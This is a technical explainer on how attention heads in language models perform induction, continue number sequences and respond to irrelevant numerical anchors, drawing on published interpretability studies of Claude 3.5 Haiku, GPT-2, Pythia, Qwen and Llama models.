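$$k_j'=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models also made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier. Ablation supports the same conclusion for small models. In those without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain from context. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models, where the main evidence that induction heads account for most of the gain is that the heads and the gain appear together.

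### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The two-term formula isn't much use for a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has too many layers between its token vectors and its later heads. An earlier Anthropic analysis of the Aunt Sally prompt traced the output back to features on the "Sally" token, meaning that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues point out that this explanation isn't useful because it leaves open why the model attended there rather than elsewhere.

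Their method, QK attribution, starts by rewriting the residual stream as a sum of features. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the model's internal activity, supplies a large dictionary of directions, of which only a few are active at any position. Researchers label each one by looking at the texts that activate it. If $d_u$ is the direction of feature $u$ and $f_{iu}$ is how active it is at position $i$, then

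$$x_i=\sum_u f_{iu}\,d_u+c+r_i,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $r_i$ is whatever the dictionary failed to capture.

The attention score $x_iW_{QK}x_j^{\top}$ is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in $x_i$ when $x_j$ stays fixed, and the other way round. We can therefore put both sums into the formula and multiply out:

$$s_{ij}=\sum_u\sum_w f_{iu}\,f_{jw}\,\bigl(d_uW_{QK}d_w^{\top}\bigr)+\text{terms containing } c \text{ or } r$$

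Each term in the double sum pairs one feature on the query side with one on the key side. Its size is the two features' activations multiplied together and then by a fixed number that the head's weights determine for that pair. Fifty active features on each side give 2,500 pairs, which researchers sort by size in the hope that a few dominate. This step is exact if the terms with $c$ and $r$ stay in the sum and the model's normalisation is treated as fixed, but the labels on the features are still human guesses.

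An invented head shows what such a breakdown looks like. Suppose that its score on "Sally" is 5, made up as follows.

| Query side | Key feature "any name" | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| Constant part | 1 | 0 |
| Feature "a relative's name comes next" | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Deleting the second key feature removes the right-hand column and lowers the score to 1.5. If the only other token with non-negligible weight is the first token of the text, which has a score of 3, the weight on "Sally" falls from 0.88 to 0.18.

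A model has many heads, and most have nothing to do with "Sally". To find the ones that matter, Kamath and colleagues take a feature at the source position and a feature it feeds at the destination, and calculate how much each head contributed to the link. The contribution depends on how active the features are, how well the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the destination feature, and the attention weight between the positions. The researchers use features from every layer so that each link crosses only one attention layer, because the number of possible routes through different heads grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed.

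### Aunt Sally

A small set of heads carried information from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the "Sally" logit and the "say Sally" features at the second "Aunt". The feature pairs in these heads suggested that the attention score combines a tendency to favour names of any kind with a tendency to favour names of aunts and uncles.

For that to work, the position of "Sally" must already contain the information that "Sally" is an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues found many links from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Most of them turned an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all the strong links went through the same group of heads. In these heads, the main pair of features was a "first name" feature on the query side and, on the key side, a "title preceding name" feature that is active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.".

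This is the two-step arrangement from 2021, but the first step differs. The simplest previous-token head attends to the preceding token, whatever it is. The heads in Haiku at least partly match content, since a first name attends to a title. The second step also looks broader than an exact match on "Aunt", because the key feature covers uncles too. A prompt with both an Aunt Sally and an Uncle Bob would be a good test of how these heads separate the two.

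Kamath and colleagues then turned down the "name of aunt/uncle" feature on "Sally" in the heads that contributed most to the link, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They did this only inside those heads' QK circuits, so the OV circuits could still copy "Sally" as before. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

That is good evidence that the feature helps determine where the heads attend. The experiment would have had little effect if the heads had found "Sally" another way, or if the model had mainly got the name from elsewhere. The switch to other aunts' names also shows that "Aunt" alone is enough for the model to predict a plausible name, and that the induction heads supply the particular one. The experiment is less informative about the query side, which it left unchanged.

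A longer name shows that several matches can operate at once. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two feature pairs contribute to the score on "Sue":

| Query side, at the second "Mary" | Key feature "token after 'Mary'" | Key feature "name of aunt/uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| "name of aunt/uncle" | weak | strong |

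To produce this table, the score needs at least two separate comparisons, which means the matrix of interactions has rank 2 or more. If a head reduced each side to a single number and multiplied the two, it couldn't make both diagonal entries large without making at least one of the others large too. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification. For example, they found that the constant part of the query interacted with general name features, which gives these heads some tendency to attend to names regardless of the query's content.

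### What a score leaves out

QK attribution explains a head's score for each position, but the softmax sets each weight by comparing that score with the scores at other positions. In the invented head, "Sally" had a score of 5 and a weight of 0.88 because the first token scored 3. If the first token had scored 6, "Sally" would have had a weight of 0.27, even though the breakdown of its score would be the same. To explain why a head attended to one token, we may therefore need to know why it didn't attend to another. The method gives a breakdown for every position, including pairs that lower the score, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the pairs that determined which token got the most attention, so someone has to look through them.

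This could hide quite simple rules. In *HeadVis*, a paper presenting a tool for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note that a head could attend to A when A is present and to B otherwise, just by giving A the higher score. The breakdown for B would look the same whether or not A is present. They don't know how often heads do this.

Kamath and colleagues also leave out the effect of position. In models with rotary encoding, the matrix between query and key changes with the distance between tokens, so part of the attention score comes from information that is not in the residual stream. This omission matters most for the previous-token step in the Aunt Sally case. If the text mentioned "Mr. Brown" and "Aunt Sally", the content match between first names and titles would let "Sally" attend to either title. Presumably "Sally" attends to "Aunt" because it is nearer, but the analysis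 doesn't cover this.

Backup heads may also explain why Kamath and colleagues had to alter so many heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't altering, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many. The 3–10% figure therefore probably overstates how many heads the model uses for this on an ordinary run.

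The paper labels each head by what it does on the prompt being studied, and the head may do other things on other texts. The method has still been useful beyond induction, and the paper also applies it to multiple-choice questions and sums.

### When a token has had several successors

Copying what followed a token last time gives the wrong prediction when something else follows it this time. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Their model predicted the first "Mrs Potter" worse after its induction heads formed than before.

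A head could avoid some of these mistakes by taking account of the words before "Mrs". Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, looked for such heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an openly available model from Alibaba. They identified five induction heads in layer 15 and gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row, so that each token had up to six earlier copies. Head 15.1 favoured the most recent repetition and head 15.6 the first. Heads 15.4 and 15.7 spread their attention about equally over all the repetitions, and head 15.7 also attended to the tokens around each match.

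When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the word order in the third repetition, heads 15.4 and 15.7 almost stopped attending to it. In a further test, they made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented three blocks of each in a mixed order. For the first three blocks, head 15.7 spread its attention over all earlier blocks. After that it attended mostly to blocks of the same version. Saanum and Schulz suggest that this involves some kind of learning, perhaps driven by prediction errors. Part of the change may have a simpler explanation, because early in the sequence there is often no earlier block of the same version to attend to.

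Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, ran a larger study with interventions. They drew a few random tokens from the vocabulary and arranged them in several fixed orders, called chunks. They then repeated the chunks many times in random sequence. With three tokens, the chunks might be:

| Chunk | After "b" comes | After "c" comes |
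|---|---|---|
| a b c | c | the start of the next chunk |
| b c a | c | a |
| c b a | a | b |

To be useful, a head has to use the tokens before "c" to work out which chunk the current "c" belongs to, because attending equally to everything that had followed "c" would help little. In a harder version, the chunks came in fixed groups, so the model could predict some transitions between chunks, but only by recognising the group.

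Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the context alone. In each model, some induction heads in later layers came to attend to successors from the right chunk, while others in earlier layers kept attending to successors regardless of the chunk. Saanum and colleagues call the later heads adaptive and the earlier ones static. They found the same mechanism in four other models, including Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B.

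They then replaced the output of every induction head with zeros and measured accuracy over 32 sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect. The induction heads are clearly necessary for this task, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from losing the adaptive heads, because it removed static and adaptive heads together. Some other heads also learned to attend to the right chunk, which may partly explain why the largest model kept some of its accuracy.

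A test closer to ordinary language used a short text whose narrator has seen the Alamo in San Antonio and then the Golden Gate bridge in San Francisco. The text then mentions the Alamo again and breaks off at "how much I liked San". In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the adaptive head 19.3 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while the static head 2.3 attended to both about equally. A preference for recent tokens can't explain this, because "Francisco" is nearer. The words just before the final "San" don't match either earlier mention, so head 19.3 must have used the reference to the Alamo, or something the model inferred from it. The result held up over 32 prompts. The experiment measured only attention and did not test whether head 19.3 determines the answer.

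### How the context reaches the induction head

Saanum and colleagues also looked for the heads that supply this context. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the output of each attention head to tell whether the current chunk was of the same type as the previous one. For several heads, the probe was right more than 90% of the time. One of them, head 13.4 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, only attends to the previous token. Another, head 14.8, attends to a run of preceding tokens.

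When they ablated head 13.4, the induction head 14.3 in the next layer still attended mainly to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the ones from the right chunk. If head 13.4 supplied only the identity of the previous token, head 14.3 should have had trouble finding successors at all.

Head 13.4 can carry information about a whole chunk even though it attends only one token back, probably because earlier heads have already moved that information to the previous position. Head 14.3 presumably gets the plain identity of the previous token from another head, since it could still find successors without head 13.4. The ablation covers only one pair of heads in one model, so other adaptive heads may get their context differently.

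Elhage and colleagues saw an early hint of this in their two-layer model. After fixing a software error in their analysis, they found that two of its induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) proposed that models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads partly because some match long stretches of text and others match short ones, and it found support for this explanation.

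In ordinary prose, a token gets more attention when it follows a longer match. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured this in Mistral-7B over 100 passages of 2,048 tokens, comparing the attention on each token with the head's average at a similar distance to remove most of the effect of recency. Averaged over all heads, a token that followed a two-token match got more than twice the attention of one that followed a single-token match, and one that followed a three-token match got even more. Classic single-token induction accounted for less than 2% of all attention.

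The softmax can turn a modest preference for longer matches into a strong one. If each additional matching token adds $\delta$ to the scaled score, a match of $m$ tokens gets a weight proportional to $e^{m\delta}$, so $\delta=0.69$ doubles the weight with each token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) works out a version of this for small transformers. Partial matches still count, but less than full ones, so the head's output is a weighted blend of what followed long and short matches. Small trained models showed the attention patterns the theory predicts.

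The same paper finds a use for attention to the marker at the start of a text. If the marker gets as much weight as three matches, a single earlier match receives a quarter of the attention, and nine matches together receive three quarters. The head's prediction is therefore weak after one example and stronger after many, as a statistician would want with small counts. Attention to the first token may thus be useful in these heads, even though the token's meaning is irrelevant.

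### Matching a sound

Context can change which match a head weights most heavily, and some heads also use inexact matches. Olsson and colleagues found an induction head in their 13-billion-parameter model that attended from a word in one language to the translation of the word that should come next. A second head worked on lines made from simple templates, where each line ended with a colon and a label for its template. At the colon after "January bird", it attended mainly to the line "April fish", which also has a month and an animal, and not to "grey bird". On a range of such problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons went to correct positions. Both heads also passed the test on repeated random tokens.

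QK attribution can show what such a head matches. Luger and colleagues examined one in Claude 3.5 Haiku on rhyming verse. At the word "gleam", the head attended strongly to the earlier line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before.

The largest feature pair in the score joined a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. An exact induction head would pair "the current token is X" with "the token before this was X". This head does the same with a sound instead of a token. It is flexible only in where it attends. Its OV circuit is that of an ordinary copying head, which takes in a line break and raises the logit of a line break.

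The query came from "gleam", so the head was helping to predict the token after it, and it copied the line break. In effect, the previous line with this sound ended at "dream", so this one probably ends at "gleam". This pattern doesn't show the model choosing "gleam" to rhyme with "dream".

Luger and colleagues found other heads in Haiku that make inexact matches, between antonyms, between kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or between the first items of two lists. Heads in early layers mostly copy exact matches, and those that make inexact matches appear in the middle layers. The usual score for finding induction heads counts only exact matches, so it misses much of the inexact matching. The explanation of the rhyming head is based on attributions for a single pair of positions. Turning down the sound feature on the line break, as Kamath and colleagues did with the aunt feature on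 "Sally", would show whether the head depends on that feature.

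## Continuing a number sequence: heads that read the latest numeral

Given a text that ends "Jeremy born in 4. Craig born in 5. Elizabeth born in", GPT-2 small predicts "6". An induction head couldn't copy this answer, because "6" appears nowhere in the text. The model has to read the "5", and then some part of it has to turn 5 into 6.

Lan, Torr and Barez (*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, 2023) traced how the model continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. One head they found, 9.1, attends strongly to the last number in the sequence and to little else. It is probably the clearest known example of attention fixed on a recent numeral.

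### Isolating the circuit

In a bare sequence such as "1 2 3 4", every token is a number, so we can't tell whether a head attends to numbers in particular. Lan and colleagues therefore placed their sequences among other words. Each prompt contained four consecutive numbers between 1 and 12, in a template such as "born in" or "lost in". They kept only prompts on which GPT-2 small gave the right answer at least twice the probability of the wrong answer, which was always the last number in the prompt. Their measure was the difference between the two answers' logits. For a prompt containing 2, 3, 4 and 5, this is the logit of "6" minus the logit of "5".

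For comparison, the researchers made corrupted prompts with the same words but random numbers, so that "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4". They never made the last two numbers consecutive, because the model might then have continued from those. To ablate a component, they replaced its output with its average over the corrupted prompts.

This average preserves the information that the prompt contains numbers but removes their order. It also removes the identity of the last number, which differs from one corrupted prompt to the next. So if performance drops, we can't tell whether a head detected the order or just passed on the "5".

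They then pruned the model:

1. Start with all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.
2. Go from the last layer to the first, ablating one component at a time. If the logit difference stays above 80% of its original value, leave the component ablated. Otherwise restore it.
3. Go from the first layer to the last in the same way, and keep alternating until a pass removes nothing.

For numerals, 14 heads remained, and together with several MLP layers they preserved 81% of the logit difference. A similar procedure for the connections between components showed which heads pass output to which other heads.

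The circuit the method finds depends partly on the order in which it removes heads. If either of two heads can do a job, the method removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. Lan and colleagues found several slightly different circuits that performed about equally well, though the most important heads appeared in most of them.

### From numbers in general to the latest one

Four of the surviving heads seem to narrow the selection step by step. The last two columns show how much the logit difference for numerals drops when each head is ablated from the pruned circuit or from the full model.

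| Head | What it attends to | Drop, pruned circuit | Drop, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | from a numeral to earlier numerals, from a month to earlier months | 28% | 14% |
| 4.4 | the same, but only if the members are in order | 33% | 13% |
| 7.11 | from the last token to the sequence members, especially recent ones | 42% | 47% |
| 9.1 | from the last token to the latest member | 35% | 9% |

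Heads 1.5 and 4.4 behaved differently on prompts that mixed months in the right order with numerals in random order. Head 1.5 linked months with months and numerals with numerals, while head 4.4 linked the months but not the numerals. Neither head linked names with names, so they don't simply link any two similar words.

Head 7.11 is harder to interpret because it also attends to the previous token throughout the text. Lan and colleagues suggest it moves what the earlier heads detected to the last position, where head 9.1 can use it. Head 0.1 also matters in the pruned circuit, with a drop of 44%, but it probably responds to any repeated token, and these templates repeat "born in" in every sentence.

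Because the templates are evenly spaced, they can't show whether head 9.1 responds to position or content. In the "born in" prompts, the latest numeral is always four tokens before the end, so a head that simply attended four tokens back would produce the same pattern. Lan and colleagues chose regular spacing because it helps the model predict the next member of the sequence.

The attention pattern is also a poor guide to how much the model depends on the head. On numerals, ablating head 9.1 lowers performance by 35% in the pruned circuit but only 9% in the full model, most likely because the pruning had already removed the head's backups. Someone who saw only the pattern would probably overestimate the head's importance for this task. In the full model, the same ablation lowers performance by 30% on number words and 44% on months, which seem to have fewer backups.

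### Where 5 becomes 6

The logit lens is a way to see how a prediction develops. It multiplies the residual stream partway through the model by $W_U$, as if the remaining layers added nothing, and ranks the tokens by their logits. The table follows "5" and "6" at the end of the Elizabeth prompt:

| After MLP layer | Leading token | Rank of "5" | Rank of "6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "order" | below third | below third |
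| 5 | "18" | below third | below third |
| 6 | "5" | first | below third |
| 7 | "3" | second | below third |
| 8 | "5" | first | second |
| 9 | "6" | second | first |
| 10 | "6" | below third | first |

The model starts to favour numbers at layer 5. After layer 8, its top prediction is the latest number in the prompt, and at layer 9 it switches to the next number in the sequence. The same switch between layers 8 and 9 occurred in 1,531 of 1,536 numeral prompts.

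Ablating MLP layer 9 from the full model reduces the logit difference by 71% for numerals and by 84% for number words and months. (Lan and colleagues report a drop of more than 90%, but their table gives these lower figures.) A large drop doesn't by itself show that a layer adds one. Ablating MLP layer 0 also reduces the logit difference by 63%, probably because that layer does some basic processing of each token that all later layers use.

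The timing is better evidence, although head 9.1 and MLP layer 9 both write between the readings for layers 8 and 9. Ablating the head lowers performance by 9%, while ablating the MLP layer lowers it by 71%, so the MLP layer probably accounts for most of the change between those readings. Lan and colleagues think that head 9.1 may strengthen the answer or act as a backup.

When the sequence is written in words, the step can have more than one part. After "six seven eight nine", the leading token is "10" at layer 9 and becomes "ten" only at layer 11. The model apparently finds the next number first and then converts it to a word.

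The attention pattern of head 9.1 therefore shows which numeral the model used, but not what the model did with it. The head could have the same pattern in a model that was about to repeat the 5 or count down to 4.

### Heads that add one

Head 9.1 tends to promote the number after the one it reads, as well as the number itself. When Lan and colleagues passed the numerals from 1 to 97 through its OV circuit, the next number was among the five highest-ranked tokens 87% of the time, compared with an average of 3% across all heads. For "78", the top three were "79", "80" and "81". The original number was also in the top five 59% of the time.

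Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads like this in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. They define a successor head by its output, without reference to its attention pattern. If $e_t$ is the vector of token $t$, they calculate

$$\text{logits}=\mathrm{MLP}_0(e_t)\,W_{OV}W_U,$$

where $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the model's first MLP layer. This is what the head would contribute to the prediction if it put all its attention on $t$ and the layers in between changed nothing. A head passes on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. A successor head has to pass on more than half of the tokens from eight kinds of sequence, among them numbers up to 200, number words, days, months and letters. Some models lack such a head, and Gould and colleagues name GPT-2 Large as one.

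Gould and colleagues found that head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B finds the next number using features that numbers share, rather than storing a separate successor for every token. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the first MLP layer and looked for the feature that mattered most to each number's successor. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share this feature, with 58.5% of them doing so in an average group. They call these "mod-10" features, because the last digit is the remainder when you divide by 10.

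The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32" and "172", and also on "second" and "February". A linear probe gave independent support. Trained only on numerals to predict the last digit, it was right for 94 of 102 other tokens, including number words and Roman numerals.

The researchers also edited the features to see whether the head's output would change accordingly. If $f_n$ is the feature for digit $n$ and $k$ sets the size of the change, then

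$$\mathrm{MLP}_0(e_{\text{fifth}})-k f_5+k f_7$$

should act like "seventh". When they passed it through the head, "eighth" came out on top among the ordinals. For the numbers from 20 to 29, such edits worked in 89% of cases where the new digit was larger than the old one, and for months in 53%. They didn't work for days or letters.

Edits towards a smaller digit mostly failed. With the numbers from 20 to 29, the head often favoured a number ten higher than intended. Gould and colleagues attribute this to the head's greater-than bias, meaning that it gives higher logits to sequence members after the successor than to those before it. The mod-10 features don't have this bias, so the head must also use other information about a number's size. It would need such information even without the bias, because a last digit of 5 doesn't determine whether the successor is "36" or "46".

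To see whether the head matters in ordinary text, Gould and colleagues collected 64 passages with numbered lists, citations or similar items. In all 64, head 12.0 added more to the logit of the correct next item than any other head did. This is strong evidence that the head helps Pythia-1.4B count, although the test didn't measure how much the MLP layers added. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer seems to contribute most of the step.

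### Any later year

The division of work is easier to see in a task with many acceptable answers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any ending above 32 makes sense. On average, the model gave valid endings 82 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

The researchers looked for the responsible components with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces what one component sends to another with what it would send on a second prompt, without changing its other effects. In the second prompt, the start year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 will favour years after 01 when it gets this input, and the model then makes more mistakes.

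The resulting circuit has seven heads in layers 5 to 9, including head 9.1, and MLP layers 8 to 11. When only the circuit processed the real year and the rest of the model processed "01", the model kept almost 90% of its original margin. With the roles reversed, the model gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

The circuit's heads attend from the final "17" to the "32". The head outputs that Hanna and colleagues examined raise the logit of "32" more than that of any other token, although "32" isn't a valid answer. The MLP layers then do most of the comparing. Layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years above 32, and layer 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years.

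Each neuron in MLP layer 10 raises or lowers the scores of a fixed set of years, and the start year determines only how strongly, so no single neuron makes the comparison. But together, the ten most important of the layer's 3,072 neurons separate earlier years from later ones fairly well. Hanna and colleagues couldn't establish whether this reflects some knowledge of number order or a memorised table of which years come after which.

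The strongest direct contributors to the answer are four MLP layers and one attention head, 9.1. The head's contribution would make sense if it treats years like other numerals. After "78" it favours "79", "80" and "81", which are all acceptable later years.

The same circuit also produces mistakes. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small again predicts a year after 32. The error is that the model favours later numbers when it should favour earlier ones, not that it reads the "32", since a correct answer also depends on that token.

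### Does head 9.1 need an ordered sequence?

Lan and colleagues tested only heads 1.5 and 4.4 with their mixed prompts, so their results don't show whether head 9.1 still attends to the last numeral when the numbers are out of order. This matters for anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a prompt sways an estimate, because such numbers rarely belong to an ordered sequence.

The year prompts suggest that head 9.1 doesn't need a number sequence, since they contain only a start year and the head is still part of a circuit whose heads attend to it. They also make it unlikely that the head just attends to a fixed distance back. In the original wording, "32" is four tokens before the end, like the latest numeral in the "born in" prompts. But Hanna and colleagues also tested a version with "started in" and "ended in", where the year is six tokens back, and one about a price range, where it is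 three tokens back. The same circuit recovered 99% and 89% of the model's performance on these versions, respectively.

However, a prompt with one start year has few numerals the head could attend to. The prompt "8 1 4" has three, and a head that relies on head 4.4 to mark the members of a sequence might spread its attention or attend to the first token instead. Hanna and colleagues also tried a list of decreasing years, "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701", followed by a year in the 1600s. The model's predictions were spread about evenly on both sides of the last year, and it relied on entirely different heads and MLP layers. The order of earlier numbers can therefore change which heads affect the answer, although head 9.1 may still have attended to the last year without affecting it.

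Someone could test this directly by checking where head 9.1 attends from the last token in the corrupted prompts that Lan and colleagues made. Spacing the numerals irregularly in those prompts would also separate the effect of position from that of content.

### Shared machinery or general damage?

Llama-2-7B, which has about 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, has similar heads. Its head 5.25 links sequence members only when they are in order, like head 4.4 in GPT-2 small. Its head 20.17 attends to the latest member, like GPT-2 small's head 9.1. The role of a third important head, 16.0, is unclear. Ablating heads 5.25, 20.17 and 16.0 from the numeral circuit reduces performance by 29%, 57% and 27%, respectively.

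Lan and colleagues then tested whether other number tasks rely on the same heads. They set the outputs of all 86 heads in the numeral circuit to zero and gave the model 50 prompts of each kind. For comparison, they did the same with 50 random sets of 100 heads. The table shows how many prompts the model then got wrong.

| Task | Numeral circuit removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting in ones | 96% | 3% |
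| Counting in twos | 96% | 8% |
| Counting in hundreds | 100% | 8% |
| Two-digit addition | 98% | 33% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 96% | 20% |
| One-digit addition | 62% | 16% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that counting, addition and subtraction share circuits. The comparison with random heads is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pruning picked heads that the model performs badly without, while most heads in a random set matter little on any given prompt. Some of the 86 heads may be important to the performance of Llama-2-7B on almost any text. Setting outputs to zero can also do damage unrelated to numbers.

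A better control would be to remove the heads that the same pruning finds for an unrelated task, such as naming capital cities. If the model could still do sums without those heads, and could still name capitals without the numeral heads, general damage would no longer be a good explanation. The study has no such control for Llama-2-7B.

The paper also has a more selective experiment, which removed only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17. This spoiled the answers to 37% of 43 questions about which month it will be after a given number of months, compared with 13% for three random heads. For questions about dates, the figures were 24% and 9%. Asked for the date 26 days after August 19th, the damaged model answered September 12th instead of September 14th. The answer is still a date and close to the correct one, so the mistake looks more like faulty arithmetic than a broken model. But the samples are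 small, and the three heads account for only part of the difference.

The best evidence for sharing comes from GPT-2 small, where Lan and colleagues kept one task's circuit and ablated everything else. The numeral circuit alone gave 114% of the model's original logit difference on months, and the months circuit alone kept 44% of its performance on numerals. For comparison, they kept only a known circuit for working out which of two people received something, which has 26 heads and all the MLP layers. The model then preferred repeating the last number to giving the next one. Damage can't explain why one small set of heads supports both numerals and months while a larger set supports neither. The experiment didn't include sums, so the case for shared arithmetic in Llama-2-7B remains weaker.

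### Tests on other models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the Pythia and Llama-2 models from 2023. The more recent experiments described here also use fairly old or small open models. They show which findings carry over between the models tested, but not how today's largest models continue a sequence.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, studied sums such as 306 + 136 in GPT-NeoX-20B, a 2022 model. They applied the logit lens after each attention layer and each MLP layer to separate their contributions. The first number became the leading token after some attention layer in 49% of the sums, and the second did in 45%. Neither appeared among the top predictions after any MLP layer. For sums with larger numbers, the correct result emerged around layers 35 to 40 and rose sharply in layer 44, the last layer.

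Again, attention seems to bring in the numbers and MLP layers seem to build the result. GPT-2 XL, which can't do these sums, showed no such division. In most cases the logit lens showed only one of the two numbers, although the model must have used both, so it evidently misses some of what attention moves. Swapping attention outputs between two sums that differed in one number or in the operator confirmed that attention layers carry this information to the last position.

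The heads themselves carry over less well. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested whether attention patterns identify the important heads in three models with about a billion active parameters. For five-member sequences, he chose the five heads that attended most selectively from the last member to itself. For the year task, he chose the five that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the start year. He ablated each set and compared the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, with the drops from ablating each of ten random sets of five heads in the same layers.

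| Task and model | Heads with the expected pattern | Random heads, average |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence, Pythia 1B | 38 | 21 |
| Sequence, OLMo 1B | 81 | 58 |
| Sequence, OLMoE 1B-7B | 2 | 21 |
| Later year, Pythia 1B | 69 | 0 |
| Later year, OLMo 1B | 1 | 0 |
| Later year, OLMoE 1B-7B | 5 | 0 |

Only the year task in Pythia 1B gives a clean result. In OLMo 1B, all five heads chosen for sequences are in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads does serious damage. For the year task in the same model, ablation barely changed accuracy but reduced the average logit difference between valid and invalid years from 5 to 3, so the heads contribute, but the model can answer without them. In OLMoE, removing heads that attend to the previous token reduced performance on sequences by 58 points, far more than removing the heads with the expected pattern did.

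Gould and colleagues define successor heads by what they output, so these results don't refute the existence of such heads. A head can attend to the latest member of a sequence for many reasons, and plenty of first-layer heads attend to the current token on any text. In its work on counting, *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) uses the term "successor-like" for a local attention pattern, without assuming that the head adds one.

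Some heads track a number without reading a recent one. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) examines how a model ends a sentence at a set length. Three heads in layer 18 carry information forward from the token that gives the unit of length. One head's output peaks early in the sentence, another's starts in the middle, and the third's peaks at the end. Their combined output is greatest just before the target length, when the token they read is furthest away.

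## Irrelevant numbers: how an anchor sways a model's answer

A head that reads the latest numeral is useful when the next token depends on that numeral. But many prompts contain numbers that are irrelevant to the question, and these can also change the answer.

Irrelevant numbers sway people's estimates too. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations after a roulette wheel had stopped on a number. The estimates were higher when the wheel stopped on 65 than when it stopped on 10. Psychologists call this shift towards an irrelevant number anchoring, and they call the number the anchor.

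Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, repeated the test on six small language models and calculated the probability each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%. Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B showed clear anchoring, while GPT-2 and two other models were less consistent. Valencia-Clavijo also left out different parts of the prompt to estimate how much the anchor added to each answer's probability. These estimates show that the anchor affects the answer, but not how that effect arises inside the model.

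*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of presenting an anchor. In one, the model first says whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gives its own estimate. In the other, a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes before a question about the weight of a pelican. The fjord figure could be a fair clue, since someone who asks about 2,500 fjords probably finds the number plausible. The slot machine number is no clue to a pelican's weight, so an answer swayed by it is harder to defend.

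Huang and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and classed between 22% and 61% of all questions as anchored, depending on the model. Among questions with irrelevant numbers, the share ranged from 5% in Qwen3-235B, which reasoned before answering, to 68% in Llama-3.2-1B. These questions counted as anchored if the answer changed significantly and by more than 20% on average, in either direction, so some answers may have moved away from the anchor.

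### A slot machine before the question

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry the influence of an irrelevant number to its answer. They took 100 estimation questions from a collection of anchoring experiments on people and gave each one nine numerical options. Before the question, the model reads a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on either a low or a high number, the anchor. It then replies with the letter of an option. For one question, the correct answer is 27 days, the low anchor is 15 and the high anchor is 49, and all three are among the options.

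Each anchored prompt has a control in which a string of Xs replaces the number. The string has as many tokens as the number, so everything after it stays at the same position. Owusu and colleagues averaged the models' answers over 20 random orders of the options to reduce the effect of any preference for particular letters. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

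They measured the effect in two ways. A model's estimate is the average of the nine options weighted by their probabilities, and they express the shift in this estimate as a fraction of the range of the options. The second measure is a logit difference,

$$m=\text{logit}(y_{\text{correct}})-\text{logit}(y_{\text{anchor}}),$$

where $y_{\text{correct}}$ and $y_{\text{anchor}}$ are the letters of the correct option and the anchor option. The change in it is $\Delta m=m_{\text{anchored}}-m_{\text{control}}$, which is negative when the anchor option has gained on the correct one.

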